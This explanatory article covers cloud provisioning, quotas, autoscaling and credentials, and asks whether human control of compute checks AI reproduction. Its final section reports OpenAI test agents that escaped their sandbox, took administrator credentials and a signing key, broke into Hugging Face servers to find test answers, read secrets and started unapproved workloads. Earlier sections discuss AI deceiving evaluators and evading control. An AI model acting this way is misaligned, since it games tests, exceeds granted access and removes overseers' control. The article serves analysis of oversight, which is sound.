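# Automated cloud and data-center operations and what becomes of human approval

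## How a workload comes to run and who can refuse it

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and network capacity over the internet. The computers are servers housed in large buildings called data centers, and the companies that own them (Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest) rent them out by the hour or the second. A workload is a program or set of programs running on such a computer, such as a payroll database, a training run for an AI model, or a copy of a finished model that answers users' questions. Engineers use the term provisioning for obtaining machines, storage and network access and preparing them for a workload. According to *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), 94 percent of enterprises use the cloud. Many companies also run their own data centers with much the same software.

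Software makes most of the decisions between a request for a machine and a program running on it. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by operating other software, are taking over more of these decisions, though people still approve some steps. Costs, outages and theft depend partly on how much those approvals prevent. So does the truth of a claim made in the debate about AI risk, that AI systems cannot multiply unless people grant them computing power.

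### From account to shutdown

A small company might want to serve a copy of a language model on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models). Serving a model means keeping it loaded and answering users. The company's request passes through eight steps: account and payment, credential, quota, rule check, deployment pipeline, scheduler, running machine and shutdown. This order is a little idealized. For instance, the company has to arrange its quota well in advance, but the provider's software enforces it only at launch.

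An account is a customer's standing record with a provider. Bills and limits are tied to it, and the provider can suspend it if things go wrong. To open one, the customer signs up and adds a means of payment. The provider can refuse at this point if the card fails or the sign-up looks fraudulent. After that, the customer rarely has to discuss payment with the provider. For example, *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, a guide to the machine-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes billing by the second, with a sixty-second minimum and no long-term commitment.

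Next the company needs a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof that a caller may act. Customers can use a web portal, typed commands, programming libraries or "infrastructure as code", which means files that declare which machines should exist. Yang and colleagues explain that all of these end in calls to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that its computers accept from other programs. A program with a valid key can therefore do nearly everything that a person can do through the portal. The provider's servers check the key and its permissions and reject the call if either is inadequate, but they do not ordinarily check whether a person sent it.

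A quota limits how much of a resource an account or team may use at one time, and it is usually the first obstacle for a newcomer who wants GPUs. AWS counts quotas in virtual central processing units (vCPUs), a measure of the ordinary processing capacity that comes with a machine. Its guide for the European Sovereign Cloud lists a default quota of 5 for standard machines and 0 for the P family, which contains its main GPU machines. One p6-b200.48xlarge, a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, needs 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's support guidance. An account with that default is therefore 192 vCPUs short, and its request to launch the machine will fail, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

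A company that wants a higher quota fills in a form describing what it means to run, and files a separate request for each region where it wants machines. According to a community member's answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, under *In general how receptive is Amazon to Service Quotas increase requests*, small requests pass automatically and large ones go to a review, where they can be refused if the use case is unclear. That answer is not a statement of AWS policy, but Google Cloud's documentation for its own AI chips describes a similar arrangement, with automatic approval for anything below a threshold. Refusal can be automatic too. The customer who posted *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?* on a Google forum quoted a console message that allowed only a new value "between 0 and 0" and gave the account's usage history as the reason.

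Once the quota is in place, the request is checked against the company's own rules. Engineers write these rules as software, a practice known as policy-as-code, and the software allows or refuses each request automatically. A typical rule blocks any machine outside an approved region, or any machine without a label naming the team that will pay for it. The software applies a rule that somebody wrote, perhaps years ago, and nobody reads the individual request.

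The deployment pipeline automatically tests a change and puts it into live use, stopping if a test fails. The change may be a few lines in a configuration file, such as an instruction to run one copy of a model on eight GPUs. The pipeline waits for a colleague to click "approve" only if somebody configured it to do so.

A scheduler then decides which machine runs each workload, and when. Large providers use their own schedulers, which customers can't see. Inside a cluster that a company rents or owns, the scheduler is often the one in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system. According to Kubernetes' documentation, it first filters out every machine that can't meet the workload's needs, in this case any machine without eight free GPUs. It then scores the rest and picks the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. If no machine qualifies, the workload waits. The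 scheduler may also evict another workload to make room, which Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework* calls preemption. A refusal at this step is usually due to a shortage or a rule that somebody set earlier. The same is true one level down, at the provider. A quota allows a customer to create machines only if the provider has them available, and Google Cloud warns customers that having quota doesn't guarantee that it will.

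Once the machine is running, it loads the model, starts answering users and adds to the bill. Anyone who objects after this point has to interrupt a working service instead of withholding a machine, and customers will notice. The company's engineers can interrupt it, and so can the provider, by suspending the account.

Shutdown ends the workload and releases the machine. AWS lets the customer decide when to "launch, stop, hibernate, start, reboot, or terminate" a rented machine. Unless a person or a program acts, an ordinary on-demand machine keeps running and adding charges without new approval. Stopped machines do not count toward the quota, so the company can shut down one model and launch another in the freed space, and the reviewer who granted the 192 vCPUs will not be told.

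### Four ways for a person to be involved

"A human approved it" can describe quite different events along this path.

Per-decision sign-off is a person's approval of one specific request before it takes effect. The clearest case is a colleague who reads a configuration change and approves it. A reviewer who assesses an application for a larger quota is also signing off on a single decision, though that decision creates a long-lasting permission.

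A standing approval is one human decision that authorizes many later requests. The standard example is the quota, which limits only quantity. In AWS's example, a customer with a quota of 256 vCPUs can launch 32 machines of one type or 16 of another, as needs change. The quota applies equally to a customer-service model and to anything else that fits on the same processors, whatever use case the reviewer read about before approving it. Rules written as code are also standing approvals, but they make finer distinctions.

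Quota management has moved toward a system in which software settles routine cases and people handle the exceptions. In November 2025, AWS announced a feature that adjusts quotas automatically according to use (AWS, 2025). Customers have to opt in, and AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes alerts at 80 and 95 percent of a quota. In the fuller mode, the software also requests increases without opening a support case. If a request does not go through, it is marked as not approved and the customer has to apply manually, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*. Customers also receive notices of the increases that were granted.

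Review afterwards means a person looks at what has already happened, usually in a log or a bill, so it can't prevent a problem the first time. A reviewer who finds an unexplained eight-GPU machine on the monthly invoice can still terminate it and tighten the rule that let it through, which is good enough for most business mistakes.

One request can involve several of these at once. Our company might have a standing quota, a colleague's sign-off in the pipeline and a monthly cost review. None of the labels shows how well the person does the job. A sign-off can be a rubber stamp, an approval step that almost never stops a request that should be stopped, and finding that out requires a test.

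### The claim that compute is a check on AI copies

The idea that people can hold AI systems back by controlling computers developed in an argument about evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, and that competition between companies and between states will then favor selfish systems, meaning those that spread at people's expense whether or not they intend anything.

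In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answered that this describes wild animals better than it describes AI. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and dogs are often meek and obedient because breeders selected for those traits. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in the same position, because human designers decide which to launch, change or abandon, and will try to weed out any that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance. They acknowledge that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed lethal ones on purpose. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, or "go feral".

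Put as an argument about computing power, the reassurance has three premises. It may be called the compute-based check.

1. An AI system needs machines to run each further copy of itself.
2. People control the machines.
3. People would refuse machines to copies they do not want.

If all three hold, AI reproduction (starting more running copies of an AI system) goes no further than people want. Writers in this debate often have something larger in mind than starting one more copy on eight GPUs. Boudry and Friederich, for example, write that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. A company releases a new model a few times a year, with its executives watching, but it may start and stop copies of an existing model all day.

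The second premise has its plainest statement in Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a model in which AI programs design their own successors. People cannot control what a program designs, Harris writes, but they can control whether to run it, because "at least at the time of writing, humans maintain control over computing resources". The mathematics has the same division of labor. If the vector *y*(*t*) records how abundant each program is in generation *t*, then

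*y*(*t* + 1) = **QF** *y*(*t*).

Each entry of **Q** gives the probability that one program designs another, and nobody controls these probabilities. **F** holds each program's fitness, which Harris defines as the computing resources that people choose to give its descendants. If people set a program's fitness to zero, its line ends, however clever its designs are. The equation expresses the compute-based check and assumes the second premise.

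The outcome then depends mainly on what people reward, which is where the third premise applies. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. The suggested remedy is to allocate computing power by objective results on a well-defined task rather than by human judgment. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a related result with a model in which people restrict AI systems that seem to serve only themselves, for example by withholding computing resources, but sometimes misjudge. A weak penalty does not discourage self-serving behavior, while a very strong one can give a system more to gain from looking compliant or evading control than from complying.

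Hendrycks had anticipated part of the reply. In one of the paper's scenarios, human overseers check an AI system's work carefully, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then drop the checks to save effort. The paper also raises the possibility that AI systems will choose which new AI systems receive computing power, which directly challenges the second premise. Hendrycks argues against the third premise that careful breeding by some developers achieves little while others build more selfish systems that outcompete theirs, and that people may come to depend on a system too heavily to remove it.

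Whether the premises still hold under automation depends partly on what each writer means by "control". Boudry and Friederich write of decisions to launch or abort "any given digital entity", which sounds like someone approving each decision. Harris writes of allocating resources, which could as easily mean setting a quota.

People can also lose influence without any AI system evading them or anyone coordinating a grab for power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human labor and thought. AI that does the work better weakens both kinds of influence, since people who no longer earn wages have less to spend and less labor to withhold. Firms that insist on strict human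 oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and the AI's work may be too fast and too extensive for anyone to supervise closely.

On this account, people can lose control over the request for eight GPUs without anyone stealing a key. Managers raise the quota because demand has grown, and later they remove the sign-off because it delays releases. Each decision may be sensible when it is made. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence declines. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape the rules and opinions that might have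 slowed them.

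## Renting machines through software and the approvals that remain

Companies have already dropped one set of human approvals because it was slow. Until about 2006, a business that wanted another server usually bought one. An engineer wrote a justification, a manager signed a purchase order and a supplier shipped the machine. The engineer then filed a ticket, a written request to another team, and a technician bolted the machine into a rack, connected it and installed an operating system. Several people could ask what the machine was for, and any of them could refuse the request. *Pharmaceuticals Test-Drive the Cloud* (Miller, 2009) quotes Dave Powers of the drug maker Eli Lilly, who said it took twelve weeks to get a cluster of 64 machines installed and ready. US government agencies took even longer, needing months to add capacity to an existing service and years to build a data center for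 a new one, according to *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (Kundra, 2011).

The delay was expensive, because a company that needs weeks to add a server has to buy enough servers for its busiest hour. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. It uses 300 × 24 = 7,200 server-hours a day but pays for 500 × 24 = 12,000, or 1.7 times as many. Real data centers used even less of their capacity, with estimates of average server use between 5 and 20 percent. Buying too little could leave a system overloaded. For the "Cash for Clunkers" car rebate program, a US agency planned for 250,000 transactions over four months, according to Kundra. About 690,000 came in within 90 days, and the system was overloaded three days after the first dealers registered.

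Amazon opened a trial version of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) in August 2006. The service charged ten cents an hour for a server and, according to AWS (2006), cut the time needed to obtain and start one to minutes. Armbrust and colleagues point out that Amazon required only a credit card, whereas Intel's computer rental service of 2000 and 2001 had required a negotiated contract. Eli Lilly's staff launched a 64-machine cluster on EC2, finished their analysis and shut everything down in 20 minutes, at a cost of $6.40.

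Amazon still limited access to EC2. Each account could have up to 20 virtual servers, "or more by special arrangement", according to AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*. There was also a waiting list at first, which Amazon later cleared by admitting everyone on it who had a valid payment method and access to its storage service, according to Barr's *Additional EC2 Beta Spots Now Open*.

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, later listed on-demand self-service as the first of five essential characteristics of cloud computing, meaning that a customer can obtain server time or storage automatically, "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". This criterion concerns only the provider's staff. A customer may still require its own managers to approve a request before it is sent,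 or require no approval at all, and a program may send the request.

### What happens to a launch request

A launch request to EC2 is a short message that gives the type and number of machines, the region, and the disk image they should start from. AWS then checks the request in roughly the following order.

1. **Signature.** The customer's software combines the message with a secret key in a mathematical function and attaches the result. AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the results differ. A match shows that the sender has the key and that nobody altered the message on the way.
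2. **Permission.** AWS looks up whether the identity behind the key may launch machines of this kind. Unless some rule allows it, the answer is no.
3. **Quota.** If the account already uses *u* vCPUs and asks for *n* machines with *v* vCPUs each, AWS lets the request pass only if *u* + *nv* ≤ *Q*, where *Q* is the quota.
4. **Capacity.** The data center must have enough free machines of that type. If it doesn't, the customer gets an error and can try again later or in another region.
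5. **Start and billing.** The machine starts from its disk image, and charges begin once it is running.

In 2009, Armbrust and colleagues wrote that adding a machine took two to five minutes. Nobody at AWS reads the customer's request during those minutes, and the customer doesn't have to say what the machine is for.

### Autoscaling

Often no person sends the launch request either. The 2006 post that introduced EC2 suggested that outside developers build a monitoring system to add machines under heavy load and remove them afterwards. AWS had its own version, Auto Scaling, by 2009, according to its *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026).

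With autoscaling, a person sets a minimum number of machines, a maximum and usually a target, such as keeping processors 60 percent busy. Software measures the load every minute or so and adjusts the number. A common rule is

*n*′ = ⌈*n* × *m* / *m*\*⌉,

where *n* is the current number of machines, *m* is the measured load per machine, *m*\* is the target, and the brackets mean rounding up. The software then keeps the result between the minimum and the maximum.

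Suppose an engineer sets a minimum of two machines, a maximum of ten and a target of 60 percent busy. If four machines are 90 percent busy, the rule gives 4 × 90/60 = 6, and the software launches two more. If ten machines are 90 percent busy, the rule gives 15, but the maximum holds the number at ten and users wait longer. If six machines are only 10 percent busy at night, the rule gives one, but the minimum keeps two running. The engineer approved none of these changes individually. When the workload is an AI model, each added machine may run another copy of it.

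The autoscaler's maximum is a standing approval, and engineers have a reason to set it high. Armbrust and colleagues describe how Animoto, a web company, went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days after it offered its service through Facebook, with its needs doubling about every twelve hours. A maximum of 500, ten times the starting number, would have cut users off on the second day. The machines an autoscaler launches must also fit within the account's quota, so a company that sets a very high maximum is relying on the quota to stop runaway growth.

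### Where people still decide

When a customer signs up, providers use software to look for signs of fraud, and staff can examine doubtful cases. Providers publish little about how often staff do this. Providers mainly want to know whether the customer will pay, although the US government proposed in 2024 that they also verify the identity of foreign customers.

Providers also make decisions about credit, since most customers pay after they use the machines. Finance staff may set terms for customers who pay large bills by invoice. The source of the money can also affect quotas. In Microsoft (2026), a support moderator suggested a manual review when a customer whose account ran on promotional credits asked for more A100 GPUs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

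People are most involved in large orders of GPUs, largely because GPUs are scarce. In *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an adviser told a customer to request GPU quota one to three months ahead because of supply problems. The adviser added that an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organizations, may improve the chances of approval. A small company may therefore wait longer than a large one, even if it gives a better reason for its request.

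Part of this business has moved to self-service too. In 2023, AWS introduced Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPU machines for a future date and a fixed period. According to AWS, since November 2024 a block can start within minutes and last up to six months. AWS's P5e machines, which have eight H200 GPUs each, became available through these blocks (*Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks*, 2024). Customers who want thousands of GPUs for years still negotiate with salespeople and lawyers.

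### How far providers have automated quota increases

Support staff once handled most quota increases. AWS now raises the quotas for on-demand machines automatically as an account's use grows, although customers can still ask for more. A contributor to AWS's question-and-answer site found no published criteria for these automatic increases.

AWS's opt-in feature for automatic quota increases applies predefined criteria, covers only some quotas and gives no detailed reasons when it refuses. AWS says that if the customer then applies manually, a support engineer who considers the circumstances may approve the same increase. When a request starts with the software, an engineer sees it only if the software has refused it, and so has no chance to stop an increase that the software should not have granted.

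AWS also encourages customers to automate their side. *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, an AWS best-practice guide, suggests that customers consider creating requests for quota increases automatically, and it calls updating limits only on a fixed schedule a mistake. A service that reaches its quota can't grow to meet demand, which can cause an outage.

Google Cloud's quota adjuster can raise GPU quotas, including those for each GPU family and for the total across all regions, according to Google Cloud. When peak use nears the limit, the adjuster requests an increase, typically of 10 to 20 percent. It never requests a decrease. If Google approved every request, a quota would grow more than tenfold after thirteen increases of 20 percent or twenty-five of 10 percent. Customers can prevent this by setting a cap manually. The adjuster is unavailable to accounts without enough usage history,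 and Google sometimes denies its requests, in which case the customer can apply manually.

Azure is less automated for GPUs. Microsoft usually responds to quota requests within a few minutes, which suggests that software settles most of them, and customers can contact a support engineer if a request fails. But most GPU machines on Azure still require a support ticket, according to *Requesting Quota Increase*, part of the documentation for SkyPilot, a tool for running AI workloads on several clouds. Providers may also email SkyPilot's users to ask how they will use the machines, and the documentation advises users to reply.

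AI agents can now file quota requests too. Google runs a server that lets applications such as Claude and ChatGPT view and adjust quotas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* includes a sample instruction to request an increase to 16 Nvidia L4 GPUs. An agent can fill in the request's justification and contact email address. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists two safety checks, which prevent a customer from cutting a quota below current use or by more than 10 percent. Neither applies to increases, though Google still has to approve those. An agent can also change the settings of the quota adjuster itself, using a tool listed in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*. Google recommends giving agents a separate identity so that customers can monitor and restrict what the agents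 do.

One program can therefore use up a quota, another can request more, and a third can grant the request. The reasons Google Cloud publishes for why an account may be ineligible for an increase include lacking a valid billing account and having too little usage history. The list does not mention an unsuitable purpose, though "other reasons" could cover one.

Newcomers may face tighter limits on GPUs than they once did. *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, an undated post by the consultancy Cloudsoft, gives a default of 128 vCPUs for AWS's P family of GPU machines, while the default in the European Sovereign Cloud is now 0. The two figures may cover different regions, so the comparison is rough. Cloudsoft notes that low limits reduce the damage if a thief takes over an account to mine cryptocurrency. Software can grant further increases to an account with a record of use and payment, but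 a new account is more likely to need a person's approval.

### What one quota decision authorizes

Amazon's p5.48xlarge machine has 192 vCPUs and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*. A quota of 192 vCPUs allows one of these machines, and a quota of 1,920 allows ten, with 80 H100s.

The number of copies a quota allows depends on the size of the model. A model with 250 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Each machine can hold one copy, so the larger quota allows ten copies at once. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Ten machines with eight H100s each could hold 80 copies.

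The same quota allows even more copies on smaller machines, because AWS counts vCPUs and not GPUs. AWS also rents the p5.4xlarge, which has one H100 and only 16 vCPUs, so a quota of 1,920 vCPUs covers 120 of these machines. A reviewer who had ten large machines in mind, with 80 GPUs in total, has approved 120 GPUs.

Customers also have good reason to request a larger quota than they need. AWS recommends adding a buffer of 10 to 30 percent to planned use. For ten large machines, that means a quota of 2,112 to 2,496 vCPUs, enough for eleven to thirteen machines. The larger quota is free because AWS charges only for what the customer launches or uses. The finance department may not notice the increase until the extra machines appear on a bill.

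The quota also covers every later restart, since it limits how many machines run at once and not how many the customer launches over time. If the company starts ten machines each morning and shuts them down each night, it makes 3,650 launches in a year on one approval. If an autoscaler replaced each machine every hour, the total would be 87,600. In general, a quota of *Q* allows up to

(*Q* / *v*) × (*T* / *L*)

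launches over a period *T*, where *v* is the number of vCPUs per machine and *L* is how long each machine runs. Halving the running time doubles the number of launches that the same approval permits. To cap total launches or total GPU-hours, the company would have to write a separate rule and keep its own count.

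## Credentials for software and the power to start machines

Now that software handles most launch requests, what runs on an account depends largely on who can use its credentials and who can issue new ones.

The power to issue credentials is greater than the power to start machines. An engineer who can start machines can use up the quota, but one who can create credentials can let any number of other people and programs do so, including programs that will still be starting machines after the engineer has left the company.

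Most credentials belong to programs. A machine identity is a piece of software's own identity, with its own credentials and permissions. Autoscalers and deployment pipelines have them. Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for managing machine identities, reports in its survey *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) that companies have 109 of them for every human identity. The survey covered 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries, according to iTnews' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*. AlgeriaTech's *The Credential Explosion No One Planned For* reports a 2025 ratio of 82 to 1 from CyberArk, now part of Palo Alto Networks, and 144 to 1 from Entro Security, another vendor.

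These ratios probably depend on what each vendor counts as an identity. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, companies in the 2026 survey expected machine identities to grow by 77 percent within a year and human identities by 56 percent. Few companies plan to hire 56 percent more people in a year, so "human identities" may well mean accounts rather than employees. But even at a tenth of the reported ratio, a company with 1,000 human identities would have about 11,000 machine identities, far too many for staff to approve each request.

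### Keys, roles and tokens

The simplest credential for a program is a long-lived key, a secret string that an engineer copies into the program's settings once and that works until somebody deletes it. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that such a key is often the fastest way to get an AI agent working. But the key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone with a copy can make the same calls, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs. Signing EC2 launch requests doesn't solve this problem, because a thief with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

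A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. An administrator decides who may use the role and what it allows, such as launching GPU machines in one region. A program that takes on the role receives temporary credentials. The administrator can change the role's permissions in one place, without tracking down every copy of a key.

A temporary credential is often a token, a short signed message that lists the issuer, the holder, the intended recipient and an expiry time. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. Some newer systems also require the sender to prove that it has a private key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

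Federation lets one system accept identities issued by another. Without it, a company that uses two systems has to create a key in one and store a copy in the other.

### A token exchange from request to expiry

GitHub, where companies store their code, can also run their deployment pipelines. A pipeline that launches machines used to need a long-lived cloud key, which engineers created at the cloud provider and copied into GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*. With OpenID Connect, a standard for passing proof of identity between systems, the pipeline can get temporary credentials instead. Secretless Authentication's *GitHub Actions* describes the exchange, which might go as follows for a company that wants to serve another copy of its model.

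1. **Trust rule.** Weeks earlier, an administrator tells the cloud provider to accept tokens from GitHub for one code repository and one branch. The rule links them to a role that may launch GPU machines.
2. **Token.** At 14:00, an engineer adds a change to that branch and the pipeline starts. GitHub generates a signed token for this run, and the pipeline sends it to the cloud provider.
3. **Check.** The provider verifies GitHub's signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. It also compares the repository and branch with the administrator's rule, and refuses if they don't match.
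4. **Exchange.** At 14:01, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role, valid for one hour.
5. **Launch.** At 14:02, the pipeline uses them to request a machine with eight GPUs. The provider checks permission, quota and capacity, and starts the machine.
6. **Expiry.** At 15:01, the credentials expire and the provider rejects any further calls made with them. The machine keeps running.

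The trust rule is a standing approval, and its wording determines which pipelines can launch GPU machines. If the administrator had named the whole company instead of one repository and branch, every pipeline in the company could have launched them. Anyone who can change the approved branch can also launch them, unless the pipeline requires a colleague's sign-off.

### SPIFFE

A company also has to identify the programs inside its own clusters. Many companies use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that gives each workload a name and a way to prove it. A workload can obtain its name, a private key, a short-lived certificate and a set of certificates for checking other workloads, according to SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs*.

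SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, issues these identities. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the SPIRE server keeps a register of identities and the conditions for issuing each one. According to Palo Alto Networks, SPIRE first verifies the machine, for example by its cloud identification number, and then the program, for example by a digital fingerprint of its file. If both checks pass, SPIRE issues a certificate, which lasts one hour by default according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. Software replaces the certificate before it expires, so no engineer has to store a permanent secret.

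Two SPIFFE systems can also be federated. In an example from Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, a production cluster accepts a workload from a test cluster only if the production cluster's operators have configured it to do so and imported the test cluster's certificates.

These checks show that a program is the one in the register, which is enough for a billing service that does the same thing every day. They reveal less about an AI agent, whose behavior depends on its instructions and on what it reads while working. An agent could receive a malicious instruction and still pass both checks, because its program file hasn't changed.

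### Whose permissions an agent uses

Security engineers try to give each identity only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. A pipeline that serves a model may need to launch one type of machine in one region, but it doesn't need to create users or delete backups. Engineers can usually list in advance the permissions an ordinary program needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply the principle to an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

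Delegation means that an agent borrows a person's permissions. The crude way is for an employee to give the agent a password or run it under the employee's account. The agent can then do everything the employee can, including creating keys, and the logs will show only the employee's name. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard, the employee can instead authorize a token for only particular actions, such as reading a calendar, without revealing a password. NIST also points to a draft standard that would help ensure that permissions shrink each time one agent passes work to another.

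The alternative is to give the agent an identity of its own. Google requires this for agents that work on its live systems, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE*. Among other safeguards, agents must have identities distinct from people's, may not use their developers' standing credentials, and get access only on demand, with the permissions they need. According to the paper, a single mistaken prompt could otherwise bring down infrastructure that serves Google's users worldwide.

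Government guidance described by Enterprise Security Tech recommends giving every agent its own identity and narrow permissions. An executive quoted there says each agent should also have a human owner who signs off on what it may do. This makes it clearer who is accountable, but one sign-off can cover thousands of later actions.

A person or a system also has to grant access on demand. If a person approves each request and an agent asks often, the person will start clicking "allow" without reading, a problem that NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy, where the person approves a planned series of actions at once. One standing approval then replaces many separate ones.

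NIST has not yet finished a guide to agent identity. Booth and colleagues published a concept paper in February 2026 for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They ask how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approved an action. The standards they consider include SPIFFE and OAuth. The proposed project covers agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that in November NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the standards. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites further comments on a rolling basis.

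### Choices at issuance

Whoever sets up a credential system has to decide who may create credentials, what each one allows, how long it lasts and how quickly someone can revoke it.

Permission to create credentials or to edit roles and trust rules should have the tightest limits, because a person or program that has it may be able to grant itself other permissions. A company can reserve these permissions for a few administrators, but it then has to protect the software that issues credentials on their behalf.

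The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources it covers. A token that can only read logs can't start a machine, however long it lasts.

A long-lived key can be faster to revoke than a signed token, but only once somebody knows the key has been stolen. Cloud providers look up a key whenever someone uses it, so a deleted key soon stops working. Many systems accept a signed token after checking only its signature and expiry time. A stolen token keeps working on those systems until it expires, unless they also check a list of canceled tokens.

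Suppose a thief copies a credential at a random moment during its lifetime of *L* hours, and the company cancels it *D* hours after the theft. If *D* is no greater than *L*, the thief can use it for an average of

*D* − *D*² / (2*L*)

hours. If *D* is greater than *L*, the average is *L*/2, because the credential usually expires before anyone cancels it. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives these averages:

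| Company cancels the credential after | Key valid for one year | Token valid for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 days | 237 hours | 30 minutes |
| Never | 4,380 hours | 30 minutes |

The one-hour token is much safer when the company is slow to notice a theft, and barely safer when it notices within minutes.

These figures measure how long a thief can use the credential, but the damage can last longer. With a quota of 1,920 vCPUs, a thief could launch ten machines with 80 H100 GPUs in total within a few minutes. If nobody notices for ten days, the machines provide 80 × 240 = 19,200 GPU-hours, whether the thief used a key or a token. After the company shuts them down, a thief whose year-long key still works can launch ten more, but a thief whose token has expired can't. During the first ten days, a narrower scope would have helped more than a shorter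 lifetime, because a credential that allowed only one machine would have limited the loss to 1,920 GPU-hours.

Short token lifetimes also offer little protection if a thief controls the program that receives the replacement tokens or has the issuer's signing key.

### Administrator credentials that no person granted

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI obtained internal administrator credentials that no person had given them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

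According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first obtained administrator credentials for an internal software service on June 26. Staff traced an alert the next day to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage, responders found the unauthorized access on July 5, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7. On July 9, the agents obtained one-year tokens for the rebuilt service, but their attempts to gain administrator powers failed at that point.

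Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 13, they obtained the signing key for OpenAI's internal service and used it to make a new administrator credential. Responders had revoked the earlier administrator credentials eight days before, but revoking a credential does little against someone who has the signing key and can make another.

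On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters and read 956 stored secrets. They also started workloads in the cluster and created connections that potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. No person had approved these workloads, and the cluster ran them because the agents had credentials it accepted. OpenAI does not report that the agents copied any model's weights (its parameters) or started further copies of themselves. But for several hours people lacked the full control over the machines that the second premise of the compute-based check requires.

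OpenAI's monitoring system had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and one created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the administrator account at 00:55 on July 20. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found among the agents' files. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the next day, and later added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. It reported no effect on its customers' data or products. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face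 breach*, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. In a later test, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make such behavior more than a hundred times rarer. Still, Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

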